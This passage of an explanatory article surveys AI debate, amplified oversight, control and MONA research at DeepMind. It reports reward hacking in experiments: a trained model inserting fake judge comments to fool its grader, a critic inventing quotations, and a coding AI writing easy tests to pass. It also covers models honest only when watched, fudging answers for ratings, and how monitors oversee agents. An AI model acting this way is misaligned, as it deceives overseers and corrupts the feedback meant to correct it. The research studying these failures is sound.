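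If Alice has no stable argument, the protocol rejects her answer even when it is true. Brown-Cohen and Irving described stability as necessary for usefulness but not for safety. Barnes, commenting on their post, was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should change many minds about obfuscated arguments. She had always seen the difficulty as telling sound long arguments from obfuscated ones, since a judge who ignores every argument that might be obfuscated can avoid being fooled. The protocol still excludes proofs in which every step must hold. She called the paper's title "a bit misleading", and Irving agreed with her comment. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, wrote that the protocol "makes progress on obfuscated arguments", which is compatible with her criticism.

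In a revision dated 23 July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues disclosed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The error came from the definition of stability, which used the probability of each subclaim given the others. The corrected definition uses the probability of each subclaim by itself. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as co-authors, found and fixed the error.

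Separately, training may not lead models to the strategies in the proof. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a one-billion-parameter language model as prover and estimator, on questions about long passages. The models did not learn to reason truthfully, and instead settled into exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or exchanging nothing informative. Guan and Hou attributed this to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient-based training can find, and argued that the models' small size did not fully explain the result. But models of this size are poor debaters, and even before training the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid probability. The experiment is better evidence that the protocol is hard to implement than that it would fail with capable models.

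### How far random checks can go

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published by Chen, Li, Xun and Brown-Cohen in October 2026, gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says which are true. Bob either shows that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or draws a subclaim at random for the next round.

Suppose everyone agrees that a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half of the papers support it, so she has lied about at least a sixth of them. Bob draws at random from the two thirds she counted as support, and his chance of hitting a lie is at least

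$$\frac{1/6}{2/3}=\frac14.$$

Bob doesn't need to know which papers are bad. If Alice had instead claimed the support of 50 papers out of 99, a single lie could have changed the result, and Bob's chance of picking it would have been 1 in 50.

The general measure is called fractional block sensitivity, written ρ. It is 4 in the two-thirds example and 100 for an argument whose 100 steps must all hold. Over *d* levels, Bob catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. With three levels of 99 subclaims each and a ρ of 4, this probability is at least 1 in 64, so repeating the debate 191 times gives at least a 95% chance of catching Alice. Checking every bottom-level subclaim would take 970,299 judgments.

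This protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question instead of on average, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on Alice's, and Li and colleagues expect this to make training less stable.

They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it uses human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. For an argument of 100 separate steps that must all hold, any such protocol needs at least 90 judgments to be right 95% of the time. So in this model, cleverer rules of this kind will not remove the obstacle that Barnes and Christiano ran into in 2020.

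Li and colleagues suggested that a future protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, or make an assumption about how people judge. Barnes had hoped for a protocol that could detect when the debaters would know which branch contained a flaw if there were one. Such a protocol could accept a long proof from debaters who understand the mathematics and still reject the dishonest argument about RSA-2048.

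## Amplified oversight at Google DeepMind

By 2023 Shah was working on these problems at DeepMind. In *Rohin Shah on DeepMind* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023), a June interview, he explained that chatbots are usually trained by having people rate a model's answers as good or bad, then making highly rated answers more likely. When raters misjudge answers, the model learns the wrong behaviour. DeepMind was testing improvements to this method on Sparrow, a chatbot much like ChatGPT. For example, the model could criticise its own answer and show the rater the criticism. Raters could also judge whether an answer followed separate rules, such as "no medical advice", which are easier for a model to learn than a single verdict of good or bad.

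Shah described debate as a more distant aim, something "we're trying to build up to at DeepMind". Wiblin had raised the concern that a model trained on mistaken ratings will learn to deceive its raters. Shah replied that the model could sometimes explain the raters' mistake to them, and that debate is meant to make it do so. In other cases, he said, people might cling to the mistake whatever the model told them. A model whose goal was to help might then fudge a few answers to keep its ratings up. Shah would count that as a success, but he didn't know whether it would happen.

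### A human who understands all the reasons

The team calls this work amplified oversight. Shah and colleagues defined it in their summary, published in August 2024 and reposted on the team's blog that October. The aim is to supervise any single situation as well as a human would if they completely understood why the AI produced its output, even when the AI has a wide range of superhuman abilities. This is close to universality, which Shah discussed in 2019, where the overseer knows everything the agent knows.

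Most researchers call amplified oversight "scalable oversight". The team avoided that term because it could suggest covering a very large number of situations, as a monitoring system does. A monitor that scans a million conversations but misses every clever lie would not be amplified oversight in the team's sense.

Amplified oversight, which aimed to supply the right training signal, was one of the team's three big bets over the previous 18 months. The second, frontier safety, tested whether models are capable of causing a catastrophe at all. The third, interpretability, aimed to understand what happens inside models, which might help with both of the other bets.

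### The 2024 judging experiments

Debate can supply a good training signal only if a weak judge picks the right winner. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, including Shah, tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), using large language models (LLMs) in every role. They gave the models instructions but did not train them for debate.

They drew 128 two-answer questions from each of nine tasks. In three reading tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, and a tool checked that their quotations were genuine. In five "closed" tasks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science, everyone had the same information, and the judge's only disadvantage was in ability. The ninth task combined text with images.

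Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, who argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge questions a single AI that argues for the wrong answer half the time, and with direct answering, in which the judge gets no help.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all the tasks. But consultancy is easy to beat, because half the time the judge hears only a case for the wrong answer. On the reading tasks, all but the weakest judge were also more accurate with debate than when they answered directly without the article, and accuracy was highest when the judge could read the article.

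The closed tasks are a better test, since a superhuman AI would have more than extra documents. There the results depended on the judge:

| Judge | Debate compared with direct answering, closed tasks |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

Kenton and colleagues thought Gemma 7B was probably too weak to learn much from a debate, and Gemini 1.5 Pro was no weaker than the debaters. GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.0 Pro are therefore the most relevant judges, and debate helped them only slightly or not at all. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally good. A p-value of 0.037 is weak support when it is the lowest of several comparisons.

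Debate looked better when the AI could choose its own side, as it would in training. The model chose the correct answer on 88% of the reading questions, 84% of the closed ones and 71% of those with images. A judge who always agreed with it would be right on 84% of the closed questions, but would reward all its mistakes. Judges came close to always agreeing with a consultant, because they found it about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. In debate, they were somewhat less accurate when the model had chosen correctly, but caught far more of its errors. This tradeoff is probably worth making in training, because a model learns to repeat errors that are rewarded.

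### Blaming the judges

Shah and colleagues acknowledged three disappointments in their 2024 summary. In theory, debate should do about as well as giving the judge all the information, but it did significantly worse. Weak judges gained nothing from debate on tasks without an information gap. They also found only limited evidence that stronger debaters make judges much more accurate, which must be true for debate to keep up with better AI.

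They suspected that the models were bad at judging debates, since the arguments seemed quite good. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence for this when they read 24 debates that their strongest judge got wrong, half of them on logic puzzles. In 11 of the 12 logic debates, the judge made a logical error of its own, often after the losing debater correctly pointed out the flaw. The other 12, on common misconceptions, were less clear, and six of them had ambiguous questions. Telling judges to reason step by step before deciding made no difference or made them worse. Kenton and colleagues guessed that the judges were replacing the debaters' reasoning with their own weaker reasoning.

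If the judges were the problem, people might do better. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) supports this with an experiment in which each participant judged only one debate, so that earlier debates could not influence the verdict. The debaters' ability matters too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found that debate without training helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

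The team's plan in 2024 was to train model judges to be better stand-ins for people, and then to train the debaters.

### Training the debaters

The training results came out in August 2026. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the debaters but left the judge as it was. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's verdicts serve as another model's reward. Shah was again a co-author. Their version of debate is simpler than the 2018 game:

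1. Alice writes a solution to a competition-style mathematics problem.
2. Bob writes a short critique of it.
3. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob gets the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob 0.25.

A single model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class learns to play both Alice and Bob. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the effects of debate training.

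When they trained Alice without Bob, she learned to fool the judge by inserting comments that posed as the judge's own, such as remarks that the solution was correct. About 90% of her solutions contained some such impersonation by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Alice's reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend.

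Alice's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7% with Bob in the game and 72.6% without him. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. That gain is modest, but accuracy also stayed near its peak as training went on, which matters more. On tasks without an answer key, developers would not know when to stop training, so a method that gets worse after its peak is dangerous even if the peak is high.

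The team also tried a weaker judge, which could not reason privately and had to reply in under 50 words. With this judge, letting Alice answer Bob's critique made up for much of the weakness. But Bob often bluffed, inventing quotations from Alice's solution, and Alice responded with capital letters and accusations. Accuracy improved even though the debates were not the honest exchanges that Irving and colleagues had hoped for in 2018.

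All of this depended on limiting the length of the critiques. In early runs without a limit, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues concluded that hacking the judge is "probably the default result" of debate training unless developers restrict the players. Their limits of up to 150 words prevented this but also stopped Bob from explaining subtle errors properly. In a similar experiment that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues found that training made solutions more accurate but also taught the critic to win with spurious objections.

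The judge was still a bottleneck. In a separate test, Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when the researchers used the correct answers to train him, but he made slow progress when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. The rules also made the judge's task harder, because it had to rule on Alice's final answer, not her reasoning. A wrong step does not prove that the answer is wrong, so a judge that finds an error may still have to solve the whole problem, which loses much of the benefit of narrowing a dispute to one checkable claim.

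The team wants to use debate for tasks that have no answer key. In a post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton gave the example of a coding agent, which should write code that people can maintain, not just code that passes its tests. Maintainability is harder to measure than performance in mathematics, and a judge may find it harder to tell a sound argument about it from a persuasive one.

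### Less cautious users

In an online discussion of safety research, a commenter argued to Shah that even a method that does well in experiments could do harm if people trust it too much, and guessed that work on debate was making things worse overall. The commenter would have worried much less if everyone who used debate were as cautious as Shah. But the commenter feared that intelligent, well-informed engineers and officials might be slightly overconfident, believe debate had solved the problem, and then develop AI faster or stop pushing for stronger safeguards.

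Shah replied that this argument would condemn most safety work in other fields. The people who put seat belts in cars probably did not spend long worrying that drivers would take more risks, and safety still improved. The commenter answered that AI is different because companies can build it without understanding it, and because a single failure could be permanent, whereas car makers can learn from crashes.

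Shah accepted that safety work can backfire, but thought the effect was too small to change which research to do. He saw the loss of stronger safeguards as a separate objection. He believed he was more optimistic than most safety researchers at AI companies about how much people would give up for safety and how much time was left, but he doubted that the stronger safeguards were feasible.

The 2026 training results suggest how the commenter's fear could come true. A developer who copied the method without limiting the critiques could end up with a critic that fools the judge, and might not notice without an answer key.

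### What perfect oversight would leave open

The team set out its overall plan in an April 2025 paper on technical AGI safety and security, which Shah and Farquhar still recommended in July 2026 as the best account of their vision. The plan has two lines of defence against misaligned AI. The first is to build an aligned model, using amplified oversight to reward the right behaviour and robust training to make that behaviour persist in new conditions. The second is to limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway, through monitoring and restrictions on what it can access. Interpretability and estimates of the model's uncertainty can support both. Together, these measures would supply the evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

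The second line exists partly because amplified oversight would not be enough even if it worked perfectly, as Shah and colleagues had pointed out in 2024. Suppose an overseer judges every answer in training correctly. A model that has learned to be honest and one that has learned to be honest only when someone can check will give the same answers and earn the same rewards. Their behaviour will differ only when nobody can check, so rewards given during training cannot distinguish them. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The team's proposed responses included adversarial training and monitoring.

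In the interview 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025 and published in June 2026, Shah said he expected to rely heavily on the second line. In the medium term, he said, the team would probably use control to argue that Gemini was safe from misalignment inside the company. Control means taking precautions that treat the model as a possibly hostile insider. An agent would have its own identity, separate from that of the employee using it, and would have to justify each permission it requested. A monitor would read the agent's reasoning and send anything suspicious to people for review.

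### MONA

Debate prevents reward hacking by helping the overseer notice it. Shah's team also worked on myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), a method that does not need anyone to notice the hacking. Shah explained MONA in the same interview.

His example is an AI that has to write tests for a program and then the program itself. If it cannot write a correct program, it can write easy tests and then code that passes them. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages this because the reward for passing also strengthens the earlier decision to write easy tests.

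MONA rewards each step separately. Suppose an AI writes tests and then code, and the overseer gives any set of tests 8 points because it cannot tell easy ones from thorough ones. Code that passes the easy tests then earns 10 points, and code that fails the thorough tests earns 2. Under ordinary training, the test-writing step gets credit for both stages, so easy tests are worth 18 points and thorough tests 10. Under MONA, that step is worth 8 points either way, so the AI gains nothing by writing easy tests, even though the overseer would not have caught it.

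This is the "myopic optimisation" half of the name. "Non-myopic approval" means that the overseer looks ahead, rewarding each step for how useful they expect it to be rather than for what happens later. The AI can still learn to plan, but only in ways the overseer understands.

MONA also discourages good ideas that the overseer fails to appreciate. Wiblin gave AlphaGo's unexpected moves as an example, and Shah agreed that the problem can't be completely avoided, because a brilliant plan and a clever hack can look the same to an observer. But a better overseer discourages fewer of them, and debate could help by improving the forecasts. A simpler aid is to have the AI explain why its plan will work.

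MONA and debate deal with different parts of the problem. MONA removes the incentive for hacks that need several steps, but an AI can still fool the overseer within one step, for instance with a false explanation of its plan. Debate is meant to expose such falsehoods.

Shah also speculated that MONA might make today's models more capable, because feedback on each step shows a model what it did well, whereas a single reward at the end does not. MONA would need far more human input. The team did not test whether it makes models more capable, though Shah said their experiments were the first he knew of to show the basic method working with language models.

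Both methods assume that developers build powerful AI with reinforcement learning. "Debate just looks pretty pointless if you're not using reinforcement learning," Shah said. He had expected developers to use it since at least 2019, so he was less surprised than others when companies began to train language models to reason with reinforcement learning.

### Not yet hard to oversee

Shah also said in December 2025 that AI was not yet capable enough to test his original worry about overseeing superhuman models. He therefore thought success in aligning models at the time was little evidence about later ones. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, Shah expects to see problems coming and thinks researchers can already make progress on overseeing superhuman systems.

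Models have become much more capable since he said this, and his team's experiment in August 2026 produced a small version of the problem when Alice, trained without Bob, learned to fool her judge. The judge was a weaker AI, not a person, and the researchers had correct answers to check against, which people overseeing a superhuman system would not have.

Irving saw a similar gap in the evidence, according to Tom Reed's summary of an interview recorded in June 2026 for the 80,000 Hours Podcast. He thought AI companies' alignment plans might work, but he saw no compelling evidence that they would keep working once AI surpassed human level. He also thought superintelligence could arrive within two to three years.
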